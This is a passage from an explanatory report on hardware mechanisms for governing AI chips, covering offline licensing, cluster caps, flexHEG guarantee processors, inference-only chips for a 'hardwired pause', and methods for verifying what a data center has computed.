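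O'Gara and colleagues summarize the two main proposals, a 2024 report by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research organization RAND and a more detailed design by Petrie from the same year. The RAND report divides the system into three parts: the license, a meter that measures the chip's use, and a throttle that limits the chip when the license runs out. The meter could count arithmetic operations, energy or data sent to memory. Petrie prefers clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor's work, because they are easy to count and relatively hard to falsify.

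Suppose that chip 4411 has just used up its sixth license. The issuer signs a new file that names chip 4411, carries the number 7 and allows 10^15 clock cycles. The chip then does the following:

1. It checks the signature with the issuer's public key, which defeats forged licenses.
2. It compares the chip number in the file with its own, so one license cannot unlock a whole warehouse of chips.
3. It confirms that 7 is higher than the number of the last license it used, which prevents reuse.
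4. It records 7 as used and lets the meter count down from 10^15. At zero, the throttle takes effect.

At 1.5 billion cycles per second, an invented but realistic speed, this license would last 7.7 days of continuous use. If the chip averages 4 × 10^14 arithmetic operations per second, it could perform about 2.7 × 10^20 operations in that time. A training run of 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in a former US executive order, would use about 375,000 such licenses, for example 15 for each of 25,000 chips. The issuer could notice such demand and refuse to renew, but it could not tell from the licenses alone whether the chips had been training one large model or serving thousands of small customers.

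The hardware must include memory that keeps its contents without power and that the owner cannot rewrite. Otherwise an owner could restore the memory to its state before a license was used and use that license again. The chip also needs a permanent device number, and a meter and throttle that the owner cannot bypass. Commercial products already use mechanisms similar to some of these. Secure Boot, found on many personal computers, refuses to start a machine whose firmware lacks a valid signature, and Intel sells licenses that unlock extra functions in some of its processors. O'Gara and colleagues describe research on such mechanisms for AI chips as nascent.

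Smaller licenses make theft less rewarding, because a smuggler can use a diverted chip only until its current license runs out, but they require more renewals. A fleet of 100,000 chips on the license above would need about 4.7 million a year, and a late delivery would interrupt legitimate work. The issuer's private key also becomes an extremely valuable target, because a thief could use it to unlock every chip. Requiring several parties to sign each license, much like Buterin's three international bodies, would reduce that risk and prevent any one government from issuing licenses alone.

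### Fixed sets and adjustable caps

Restricting which other chips a diverted or unlicensed chip can work with also limits what it can do, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips that exchange data constantly. The same RAND report describes a "fixed set," in which the manufacturer assembles chips into a pod. The chips communicate at full speed inside the pod but only slowly with anything outside it.

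A slow outside connection can greatly slow training across several pods. In a hypothetical case, pods jointly train a model with 70 billion parameters, and after each training step every pod must send out its proposed changes to the model. At two bytes per parameter, that is 140 gigabytes. If a step takes 10 seconds to compute and the outside connection carries 1 gigabyte per second, the pods compute for 10 seconds and then wait for 140, so they do useful work about 7 percent of the time.

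Someone might get around the limit by having the pods exchange changes only once every 100 steps. By the same arithmetic, the pods would compute for 1,000 seconds and wait for 140, so they would be busy about 88 percent of the time. Training this way may produce a somewhat worse model, but researchers are improving such decentralized methods, and O'Gara and colleagues regard them as a growing threat to limits on networking. Licensing and location checks are less vulnerable because they apply to each chip however the owner connects it.

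A fixed set of chips needs a root of trust, a protected component that each chip's other security checks rely on. The chips must also be able to detect unauthorized changes and disable themselves in response. Repairs are awkward because chips in large clusters fail fairly often, and the set must accept genuine replacements without letting the owner add other chips at will.

An adjustable cap on connections between chips is more flexible. Each chip checks the identity of the others before exchanging data and accepts connections only up to a limit, which a regulator can raise or lower. The most promising way to enforce the cap is to encrypt everything that leaves the chip and control who receives the keys. The H100 can already encrypt its traffic to the server's main processor, but O'Gara and colleagues say that the faster links between GPUs would probably need similar circuits. They also warn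 that a few compromised chips could connect separate clusters. An attacker might therefore need to break into only a handful of chips, whereas defeating a licensing system could require breaking into every one.

| Mechanism | What it proves | What it prevents | Dependence on the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay-based location check | The signing key is within a certain distance of a landmark | Nothing by itself | The owner must connect the chip and let it answer |
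| Fleet Intelligence | The identity, condition and approximate location of enrolled GPUs | Nothing by itself | The owner must install the program and keep it running |
| Offline licensing | The issuer permitted a certain amount of use | Full-speed use after the license runs out | Low: an owner who does not renew loses performance |
| Fixed set | The chips in the pod are the ones the manufacturer put there | Fast communication outside the pod | Low, except for repairs |
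| Adjustable cap | How many chips may communicate | Clusters above the current limit | Low if the chips enforce the limit themselves |

Location checks and licenses work better together, because a smuggler otherwise has no reason to answer a location check. If the issuer renewed licenses only for chips that had recently replied to a nearby landmark, a chip that didn't reply would soon stop being useful. Data centers without an internet connection would need another arrangement, such as a visit from an inspector before each renewal to confirm that the chips are there.

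### Silent chips, borrowed identities and stale inventories

A chip that stops responding may have broken or been smuggled to China. Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer that smugglers typically buy chips through a shell company in a third country, relabel them and ship them to China, after which the company disappears. Nobody would then be left to install a monitoring program or answer a regulator's letter. The warning sign is a chip that appears in the sales records but has never responded, or stopped responding soon after delivery. To spot such chips, authorities need a complete list of chips sold and a rule for how long a chip can go without responding before somebody visits.

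Fraud is harder to notice when another device uses the chip's identity. A delay check locates the chip's private key and relies on the chip being in the same place. If an owner extracts the key, a cheap computer in Malaysia could answer every challenge while the accelerator runs in China. If replies came from two distant places under the same identity, the fraud would be visible, but a careful smuggler would keep the real chip offline. Power and temperature readings unlike those of a working GPU might also reveal the fraud, unless the owner faked them too.

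In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by physical characteristics of its hardware instead of a key. Their method recognized individual GPUs with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small tests. It would have to work across hundreds of thousands of chips, keep working as they age, and withstand owners trying to make one chip imitate another.

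Quantum physics may eventually make it possible to check a device's location without trusting the device. Help Net Security's *Quantum position verification could lock remote hackers out, NIST shows* (2026) describes an experiment by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology with two stations 195 meters apart. One station sent a photon from an entangled pair to a device between them, and both sent random numbers that determined how the device measured it. Someone cheating from elsewhere would answer too late, and copying the photon for accomplices would disturb the results. A physicist on the project expects practical use to be more than a decade away. The test would locate only the photon detector, so someone would still have to show that the GPU was in the same building.

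Inventories go out of date as owners replace broken chips, resell old ones and go out of business. If an inventory lists 10,000 chips and 9,700 respond, the missing 300 may be scrap, spare parts or smuggled goods. Smugglers can pass off diverted chips as normal failures unless owners must return or destroy broken chips under supervision. Inventories are also incomplete from the start. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier chips to the company that owns them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, some belong to known smaller companies, but hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner.

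Random inspections can expose both borrowed identities and stale inventories at a modest cost. Suppose a company has diverted 500 of the 10,000 chips on its list. An inspector who asks to see 50 chips chosen at random from the list has about a 92 percent chance of picking at least one that is missing. With 100 chips, the chance is over 99 percent. The inspector should have each chip sign a challenge on the spot, because a serial number is easier to counterfeit than a key. These inspections cover only chips on the list, so they offer no protection against a cluster that the owner never declared.

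### What location adds to defense

IAPS separates three questions that export authorities need to answer: where a chip is, who uses it, and what they use it for. Delay measurements help answer only the first.

That answer is still valuable because it can show within days that a shipment has gone missing, which gives authorities a chance to cut off the supplier before the next one leaves. Reliable location checks might also let a government permit chip sales to a third country that it would otherwise ban for fear that the chips would end up in China. Against attackers, the checks help only by keeping large amounts of computing power from those who would have to smuggle chips to get it.

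Foreign customers can also rent chips without moving them. Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* mentions a report of 36,000 Blackwell chips installed in Malaysia for use by ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. A perfect location check would place all of them in Malaysia but would not show who was using them. A critic writing for Tech Policy Press similarly argues that a GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China.

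In a study published in November 2026, the research group Unemployment Labs found numerical traces of Blackwell chips in six models from four Chinese companies, although the United States does not permit exports of these chips to China. The group cautioned that the traces do not show where the chips were or how the companies got access to them, according to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026). Complete location records could have helped to distinguish smuggling from renting. This distinction matters because tracking chips addresses smuggling, while renting requires checks on cloud customers. A US rule that came into force on November 19 addresses renting by requiring an export license for advanced chips going to any data center that provides more than a set amount of remote computing to companies with headquarters in China, according to Holland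 & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

Knowing the customer's name is not enough to determine what the chips are computing. A map of the world's accelerators would show how much computing capacity each state has, but not whether it uses that capacity for offense or defense.

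## Building enforceable rules into chips

A license that counts clock cycles can limit how much a chip computes, but it cannot distinguish one large training run from thousands of small jobs. Enforcing a rule about training requires hardware that can examine the computation, or hardware that cannot train models. The flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee) design adds a small programmable processor that checks an AI chip's work against rules the parties can change. A proposal from October 2026, the "hardwired pause", would replace today's accelerators with chips that run existing models but are of no practical use for training new ones.

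### What the guarantee processor sees

Petrie and colleagues' design puts the AI chip, its memory and a guarantee processor inside one secure enclosure. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and everything outside, and can read the data and instructions passing in both directions. To verify a claim, it checks the computation and signs a statement, for example that a model's training used fewer than a given number of FLOP (arithmetic operations). The statement reveals neither the exact total nor the model. To enforce a rule, the processor also blocks the chip when a computation would break the rule. For example, a rule could require particular safety features in any model trained with more than a certain number of FLOP.

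Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, list the information the processor could use:

- The chip's memory holds the model's weights, so reading it can confirm claims about the model's architecture.
- The instructions sent to the chip indicate what work it is doing, provided the chip really carries them out.
- Network traffic shows how chips divide a computation among themselves.
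- Built-in counters record arithmetic operations and memory use.
- Power consumption is difficult to falsify without altering the hardware.

An owner trying to deceive the processor would have to falsify all of these consistently. Traffic between chips is especially important because a single chip may appear to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication whatever the cluster is doing.

Petrie and Aarne favor an interlock, a component on the chip's data path that everything entering or leaving the chip must pass through. A monitor beside the data path receives only what the owner's equipment passes to it, but an interlock handles the real data. It also requires no knowledge of the accelerator's internal design, so engineers could adapt it to new chips fairly quickly. But a slow interlock slows the whole chip.

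The guarantee processor can be much slower than the chip it checks. Petrie and Aarne suggest about 1/192 of the computing power of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, which is enough to recompute a small random sample of the chip's results and check that they match.

Rival governments would also have to trust that nobody had hidden a backdoor in the processor. The designers could publish the full design, and inspectors could compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. Another option is to install three processors, each from a different manufacturer, and use the answer that at least two of them give, so that one dishonest manufacturer could not change the result.

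### How chips form an encrypted cluster

Training a large model takes thousands of chips, so the guarantee processors need a way to identify which chips are working together. Petrie and Aarne propose the following procedure.

1. The operator declares which chips will send data to which others.
2. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of the chips it will send data to. It can use a local table, or ask an outside authority that may refuse or set limits.
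3. It generates a random session key for its outgoing data.
4. It encrypts this session key with each approved recipient's public key and sends the results.
5. The recipients recover the session key with their private keys and load it into their decryption circuits.

After that, only approved chips can read the data. The outside authority could use this procedure to enforce an adjustable cap on cluster size, for example by refusing to approve more than 1,000 chips.

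The procedure uses one session key per sender, because chips often send the same data to many others. If every chip in a 1,000-chip cluster sends data to every other, this takes 1,000 keys, compared with 999,000 if each sender used a different key for each recipient. But an attacker who breaks into one chip can use the keys stored there to read what the other chips send and to imitate them. To make imitation harder, each chip could occasionally use its private key to sign a fingerprint of everything it has sent.

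### What the encryption would cost

Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost of encryption for an Nvidia H100. The cipher they chose, AES-256, processes data in 14 rounds of about four operations each, or roughly 50 operations per byte. Checking that nobody has altered the data adds half as much again, for a total of 75. The H100 can perform 1.98 × 10^15 simple operations per second, and its links to other GPUs carry 900 gigabytes per second, so encrypting that traffic would take

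900 × 10^9 × 75 / (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 3.4%

of the chip's capacity.

| Traffic encrypted | Bandwidth | Share of the H100's capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Chip to its memory | 3,000 GB/s | 11.4% |
| Chip to other GPUs (NVLink) | 900 GB/s | 3.4% |
| Chip to the server and wider network (PCIe) | 128 GB/s | 0.5% |

Petrie and Aarne's calculation for PCIe mistakenly repeats the memory bandwidth of 3,000 GB/s. Using 128 GB/s, the figure they give elsewhere, produces their answer of 0.5 percent.

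These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates of the extra work, and they don't predict how much a real chip would slow down. The H100 reaches its peak rate only on matrix multiplication, which encryption doesn't use, so encrypting on the GPU could take considerably longer than they suggest. Dedicated circuits would avoid most of the delay, because they can compute the AES part before the data arrives.

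Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that data-center owners would accept extra costs of 1 to 2 percent ordinarily, 5 percent if regulations required it, and 20 percent with strong high-level support. If the shares of capacity translated directly into cost, encrypting the links between GPUs would fall within the 5 percent limit, but encrypting memory as well would exceed it. Putting the memory inside the enclosure avoids the cost of encrypting it, because the data then never crosses a boundary that an attacker can reach.

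### How the rules change

A phone's manufacturer signs each software update, and the phone rejects any update without that signature. A flexHEG would require signatures from several parties, for example three out of five. Replacing all the firmware could require more signatures than adjusting a number within an agreed range, and an update could also change who signs future ones. The agreement itself would have to settle which governments hold the keys.

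If the parties only want verification, owners can install updates when they like, because each signed statement specifies which rules the processor checked. For enforcement, updates can't be optional, since an owner could avoid a stricter rule by not installing it. Petrie and Aarne propose an expiring license that also specifies the oldest firmware version allowed. With a three-month license, an owner could delay a new rule by up to three months. Shorter licenses reduce the delay but mean more work for operators, especially in data centers without an internet connection. One-way links could carry licenses into such facilities without letting any data out.

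The license also needs a reliable clock. If the chip counted its own cycles instead, an owner could leave it idle and use the remaining allowance after the rules changed.

Owners may worry that the signers will use updates to shut down their chips. The designers could include a permanent fallback mode that lets the chip run at reduced speed whatever the signers decide. But if attackers found a flaw in the fallback mode, the signers could not force owners to install a repair. The parties would also have to agree on the speed, because a fast fallback mode would weaken every future rule and a very slow one would give owners little protection.

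### Four ways to add it

| Location of the checking logic | Security | Readiness, as estimated in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated into the accelerator's chip or circuit board | Strongest, because signals inside a chip are hard to alter | 1–4 years to reach new designs, plus the time to replace older chips |
| Retrofitted as an extra or replacement component | Weaker, because an owner may be able to detach it or feed it false data | 2–4 years if integration is straightforward |
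| Firmware on processors already in the accelerator | Moderate, because only signed code runs, but a physical attack can defeat the signature check | 2–4 years if integration is straightforward and manufacturers help |
| Software on the server's main processor | Weakest, because an owner can run other software instead | Soonest |

The software option relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor that isolates a program and can attest to what it runs. Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are developing TEE-based systems that produce signed records of how a developer trained a model. These records can support a claim about past work, but they do not prevent the processor's owner from doing something else later.

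Software and firmware together could provide some enforcement without new hardware. The firmware would stop the chip unless it regularly received a new license, which the issuer would grant only after receiving acceptable records from the software. This might be enough for domestic regulation, where a company would find it hard to hide a major effort to break the system, but a state with unrestricted access to its own chips could probably defeat it.

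Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising component for a retrofit by outside engineers. Modern cards contain programmable processors and encryption circuits, and operators can replace one manufacturer's card with another's. Amazon's Nitro system already uses network cards to keep its cloud customers' virtual machines apart.

However, data sent between GPUs over NVLink never reaches the network card. On an H100, NVLink has about seven times the bandwidth of the PCIe route to the network. The card would therefore be a complete interlock only if one enclosure held every GPU in the NVLink group. The card could also read the GPUs' memory directly, but a sophisticated owner might falsify those readings. Large cloud companies have their own network hardware and protocols, which would be costly to replace.

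*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares the flexHEG design with two alternatives. The first, another of Petrie's proposals, spreads about 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each able to switch off essential functions. At 40,000 transistors per block, they would take up about 0.5 percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks instead of one processor, but no single protective boundary surrounds them. The second alternative reuses counters already on the chip. It is the cheapest option, but Ansari considers it the weakest against a determined owner. Manufacturers designed the counters for debugging, and anyone who controls the firmware can reach them. He suggests using the counters for domestic rules in the near term and enclosed guarantee processors where the stakes are higher.

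### Where proofs help

The guarantee processor is a good candidate for formal verification because it can be small, simple and open to inspection, unlike the accelerator it monitors. Petrie and Aarne's pseudocode for approving updates shows what engineers could prove.

The program goes through a list of signatures, each labeled with a signer's ID. It skips a signature if the ID is unauthorized or already counted. If the signature matches the public key for that ID, the program adds the ID to a set, and it accepts the update once the set has *k* members. The proof is short because the set starts empty and each step can add only a new, authorized ID with a valid signature. Any update the program accepts must therefore have valid signatures from *k* different authorized IDs.

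The program counts IDs rather than parties, however, so if the authorized list contained the same public key under two IDs, whoever held that key could sign once and be counted twice. Engineers would need to add a precondition that all the keys on the list are different, and prove that no later update to the list breaks it. The program would also accept an old firmware version with a known flaw, because the parties once signed it. Petrie and Aarne include a separate safeguard, rollback protection, which rejects firmware older than a version number stored in secure memory.

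The same reasoning applies to the other parts of the processor.

| Part | What engineers could prove | What the proof would not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Boot code | It starts only signed firmware with a recent enough version number | A voltage spike that makes the signature check pass wrongly |
| Update logic | It requires *k* different authorized keys | Stolen keys, or signers who approve a bad rule |
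| Cluster formation | It sends session keys only to approved chips | An approved chip whose private key an attacker has copied |
| Rule checker | It blocks any computation whose recorded total exceeds the limit | False records, and dangerous work below the limit |
| Circuit design | It carries out every instruction correctly | A factory that builds a different circuit |

Some rules are much harder to prove things about than others. Engineers can state exactly what it means for more than 1,000 chips to work together, but a rule against reinforcement learning needs a definition that covers every disguised version of it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a language model could look for disguised violations. No current proof technique could guarantee that the model's judgments are correct, so a verified processor might enforce a wrong judgment.

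Evidence about the components available today is limited. Petrie and Aarne write that the security logic on small processors inside Nvidia's GPUs "appears to be formally verified". They do not say which property, and it could be as limited as the absence of run-time errors. Ansari names two open-source roots of trust, OpenTitan and Caliptra, as possible starting points for the guarantee processor. Any proofs about their boot code would apply only to the parts that engineers reused unchanged. The interlock and the rule checker would be new and would need their own proofs. The low cost of verifying xv6 suggests that verifying the software would be affordable if the designers keep it to a few thousand lines.

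### Prototypes and funding

Petrie and Aarne mention one existing flexHEG prototype, which measures an accelerator's power use in fine detail. It tests one source of information, but measuring power doesn't let a device inspect data or block a computation. In April 2026, Ansari rated on-chip metering, including the flexHEG version, as technically plausible but said it had no working prototype.

ARIA paid for the 2025 design studies. As a next step, Petrie and Aarne proposed a project costing $10 million to $100 million, with separate teams for the enclosure, the guarantee processor, the recording of computations and the checking of rules. Their estimates for these parts add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not including the work of combining them into a complete system.

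They also wanted flexHEGs to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the huge data centers planned for the second half of the decade. That date now looks unrealistic. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, so even a project that began when he wrote would finish in late 2027 at the earliest.

AI companies may pay for some of the components because they want to stop thieves from copying their models. Petrie and colleagues report that Amazon is developing network cards that would encrypt all traffic between its servers. But customers who want to protect their own models have no obvious reason to pay for a processor that enforces other people's rules.

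### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper on a simpler kind of control. Factories would stop making chips that can train leading models and instead make inference-only chips, which can only run finished models to produce answers. Two of the researchers, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the idea in an interview with Nautilus.

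Training a model involves repeatedly calculating how each weight contributed to the model's errors and then changing the weights, which stay fixed during inference. According to Holliday, an inference-only chip would restrict the operations that training needs, and designers could also make it run only approved models.

The most restrictive version builds one model's weights permanently into the circuit. Taalas, a Canadian company, already designs such chips to make inference faster and cheaper. Network World's *AMD to buy Taalas, maker of model-specific AI chips for enterprise inference* reports that the chipmaker AMD has agreed to buy the company. According to AI Central, Taalas claims it can ship chips about two months after receiving a new model, because only two of roughly 100 metal layers have to change. To save energy, Chinese researchers, including some at the chip company Cambricon,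 proposed a similar design in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025).

Analysts told Network World that customers might avoid model-specific chips because each chip becomes obsolete along with its model. A pause in AI development would remove much of this problem. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday point out in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* that these chips become more attractive when no new frontier models are coming.

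A flexHEG could allow a hospital to train a small diagnostic model while blocking a much larger training run, and its rules could change as people learned more about the risks. An inference-only chip would block both runs. The inference-only proposal would make up for this with "scientific preserves", internationally governed facilities where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared projects. The advantage of a chip with built-in weights is that it has no rule for an attacker to rewrite, and a stolen signing key would not turn it into a training chip. A programmable inference chip that accepts only approved models would still need secure keys and a trustworthy check, much as a flexHEG does.

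### How long a pause could last

Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday say in Mint that the pause could continue for "a decade or more", depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Fithian estimates that training GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, probably took more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. A project of that size would be hard to keep secret.

But the number of chips needed would fall over time. If the computing power needed to match Astra halves every three years, then after ten years about 10,000 chips could match it in the same time. If it halves every year, about 100 could. These rates are invented, and going beyond Astra would take more chips in either case. A pause might also slow efficiency gains by leaving researchers fewer chips for experiments. Still, the claimed duration depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves.

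Growth in the number of chips creates a similar problem. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) warns that if computing power keeps growing during an ordinary pause, a state that secretly resumes development can surpass the most advanced pre-pause AI sooner. Halting production of chips that can train AI would largely prevent this, as long as owners could not adapt newly made inference chips for training.

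*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that owners could probably repurpose some existing inference chips, such as Amazon's Inferentia, for training without much effort. It rates chips that are truly unsuited to training as moderately feasible within one to four years.

Current inference systems also depend on chips that can train. A model first processes the user's whole prompt in parallel, then generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. AI Central's *Tools For The Job* describes new systems from Nvidia and from AMD and Cerebras that use specialized chips to generate the answer but ordinary GPUs to process the prompt. Designers of inference-only data centers would need a replacement for those GPUs. Processing a prompt requires the same kind of dense, parallel arithmetic as training, so it may be difficult to design a chip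 that processes prompts well but trains poorly.

### Reinforcement learning and permitted research

Reinforcement learning makes inference part of training. The model runs inference to attempt many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to favor the successful ones. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* explains that agents trained this way need large amounts of inference. As an illustration, if the attempts took 80 percent of the computing power, a cheater could produce them on legal inference chips and hide a training cluster only one-fifth as large as it would otherwise need.

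This loophole is more serious with inference chips that accept any weights, because they can run each new version of the model as training proceeds. A chip with built-in weights can produce attempts only from the original version, and these attempts become less useful as the new model diverges from that version. A cheater could still use the original model's answers to train a different model, but that is a much weaker form of the loophole.

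An approved model could also help design better training methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that inspectors would have to make sure nobody used a sufficiently capable model for prohibited research. Inference needs relatively few chips, so inspectors would have to monitor virtually every relevant cluster. Holliday says AI systems could not improve themselves by training successors on inference-only chips. But those chips could still run research that makes secret training elsewhere more efficient, which would shorten the pause. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a stopgap rule requiring companies to devote all their computing power to inference for outside customers. The companies would have none left for their own experiments, although customers could still ask the models research questions.

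Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that reducing the risk enough will take many years, far longer than the US lead over China, so some international agreement is probably necessary. The October proposal assumes that both countries want to pause if each can verify that the other has paused.

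Even with that agreement, millions of chips capable of training would already be in data centers when the pause began. The proposal is to register these chips, verify that nobody is using them for training, and phase them out as replacements arrive. Fithian acknowledges that the verification tools are still being developed and will take time to become reliable. So for the first years, the hardwired pause would depend on whether inspectors could tell what ordinary accelerators were computing.

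## Checking what a data center has computed

Inspectors need an exact claim to check, such as "nobody has used these chips for a training run above 10^25 FLOP". Ansari explains that the EU's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, and imposes extra duties on its developer. But the EU relies on developers to report their own totals and has no independent technical way to check them.

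A cluster of 10,000 chips can reach this limit in about a month. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second and training achieves 40 percent of that rate, the total after 30 days is

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP.

To accept the claim, inspectors must establish that the declared work is what the owner says it is, and that the chips did nothing else. But owners want to keep their models, data and code secret. Each method proposed so far does part of this job.

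### Memory snapshots and recomputation

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed recording evidence on the chips themselves.

1. At random times, firmware on each chip computes a hash of the model weights in the chip's memory and adds it to a log. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes, and nobody can practically work back from it to the weights.
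2. The owner keeps a transcript of every training run. It contains the data, the code, the settings and regular saved copies of the weights, called checkpoints.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random, read their logs and ask the owner which run each hash came from.
4. The owner produces the matching weights and transcript. Inspectors then repeat a short stretch of the training to see whether it really leads from one checkpoint to the next.

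The hash commits the owner to the weights in the snapshot, so the owner cannot substitute harmless ones later. A secret training run would leave hashes that the owner could explain only by revealing the run or forging a transcript.

Snapshots can be infrequent. If each chip takes them at random times, once every ten days on average, about 5 percent of the chips will take none during a 30-day run. In the 10,000-chip example, roughly 9,500 chips would still hold evidence. That evidence is reliable only if the owner has not tampered with the firmware or signing keys.

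### Which data went into a model

A training transcript can be fake even if its final weights are correct. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) looked for cheap ways to detect such fakes, because repeating every training run would require governments to spend as much on computing as all developers combined.

Their main test uses the fact that a model temporarily memorizes its most recent training data. Right after training on a batch of text, the model predicts that text better than similar text it was not trained on, and the advantage then fades. Inspectors can therefore take a few examples from each stretch of the claimed data and check that the model's performance on them jumps at the checkpoint saved just after that stretch. If the owner invented the checkpoints or skipped much of the data, the jump will be missing or too small.

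Choi and colleagues also require the owner to derive the starting weights and the data order from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing one character in one document would then change the order completely. This prevents the owner from constructing false data, step by step, that leads to weights it already has.

The method was tested on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, trained in 18 segments on about 8.8 billion tokens. The new tests examined 1 percent of the data and used 1.3 percent as much compute as the training. They detected transcripts combined from two different runs and fake checkpoints inserted between real ones.

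The memorization test cannot detect extra data that the owner never mentioned, because inspectors don't know what to test for. Repeating a segment of the training run reveals the extra data, but each of the 18 segments takes nearly 6 percent of the run's computation, so inspectors can repeat only a few. Large additions often cause an unusually big change in the weights, which inspectors can use to decide where to look, but they would miss a modest addition to a few segments.

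Choi and colleagues describe their tests as heuristics that future attacks might defeat. The memorization effect grew stronger as models increased in size up to a billion parameters, but frontier models are far larger. Inspectors must also see all the data, code and weights, which a rival government would be unlikely to allow. The method does not cover reinforcement learning, because the model produces its own training data during training, so nobody can fix the data's order in advance. This is a serious gap because so much current training uses reinforcement learning.

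### How many checks are enough

Suppose forbidden work occupies 1 percent of the intervals in a data center's records. Each random check has a 99 percent chance of missing it, so 300 checks have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding it at least once.

| Share of intervals with forbidden work | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

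The number of checks needed depends on the share of work that is forbidden and hardly at all on the number of records, which is why sampling is practical. Larger owners require more checks, though, because a given run is a smaller share of their work. A 10^25 FLOP run would fill the 10,000-chip cluster for a month, but it would use only about 0.08 percent of a year's computing at a company with a million such chips. Finding it there with the same confidence would take nearly 3,800 checks.

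The calculation holds only under certain conditions:

- The records cover every interval on every chip. Inspectors can never draw an interval that is missing from the list.
- The owner commits to the records before learning which ones inspectors will check, and cannot predict the choice.
- Inspectors draw intervals independently from the whole period. Three hundred consecutive intervals might all fall in an innocent afternoon.
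- Each check recognizes forbidden work when it sees it. If a check succeeds only half the time, the chance of catching the 1 percent violation with 300 checks falls from 95 to 78 percent.

Honest owners must also be able to pass the checks. If 1 percent of honest records fail by accident, 300 checks of honest records will produce three false alarms on average, so inspectors need a more careful second test before they accuse anyone.

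### Declared computations and FLOP counts

Snapshots show that a particular model was in memory, but the 10^25 limit applies to all the computing that went into it. Petrie and Aarne propose that the owner declare each operation as a step in a computation graph, which records what every chip calculated, from which data, and where the result went. The owner can declare the whole graph in advance or add each step as it happens, which suits models that choose at run time which of their parts to use. The guarantee processor, the small checking chip in their design, would recompute random pieces of the graph to confirm the declaration.

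Petrie and Aarne estimate that for a full record, each chip would generate 10 kilobytes of graph per second, so 100,000 chips would generate a gigabyte per second, or about 86 terabytes a day. They therefore suggest that each chip keep only a running table of FLOP counts.

If chips simply passed along a total with each result, they would count some work twice. In the paper's example, chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result and that total to chip B. Chip B performs 1,000 more and sends its result back with a total of 3,000. If chip A adds that to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the chips performed only 3,000 operations.

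The solution is to list each chip separately. Chip A sends its data with the entry "A: 2,000", and chip B returns "A: 2,000, B: 1,000". For each chip on the list, the receiver keeps the higher of the old and new numbers, and the sum stays at 3,000. A table for a million chips takes up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes the chips exchange anyway.

Checking what a data center has computed would catch an owner who claims to use 80 percent of it for customers and 20 percent for training while using all of it for one large training run. Ordinary bookkeeping might miss this because the owner keeps the records.

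The count could still start again from zero if someone brought an earlier run's results back into the cluster as ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that auditors certify where large amounts of incoming data came from, or that the hardware hold the data back until it is several months old. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP per run and a three-month delay, a cheater who needed 10^27 would have to chain ten runs together and wait out nine delays, or 27 months. (Petrie and Aarne count ten delays and get 30.)

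They mention one exception that matters for reinforcement learning. A chip's work is added to another chip's count only if data passes between them, so the count may miss failed attempts that a chip discards without sending. If a model makes ten attempts at a problem and the chips pass on only the best one, the count could leave out most of the computing. A rule could require chips to report discarded work too, but the basic scheme doesn't include one.

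### Fingerprinting the traffic

FLOP counting needs a trusted processor beside every chip, and the rivals must agree that nobody has put a backdoor in it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway device that would avoid this requirement by monitoring the cables between the data center and the outside world.

1. It replaces the parts of each data packet's header that a sender could use to hide a message. The replacements are random numbers that both sides helped to generate.
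2. It holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries no message.
3. It computes hashes of the contents and sends only the hashes to the inspectors.
4. Later, the inspectors choose some of the hashes. The owner sends the original prompts and answers to a secure facility, which runs the model again and checks that the result produces the same hash.

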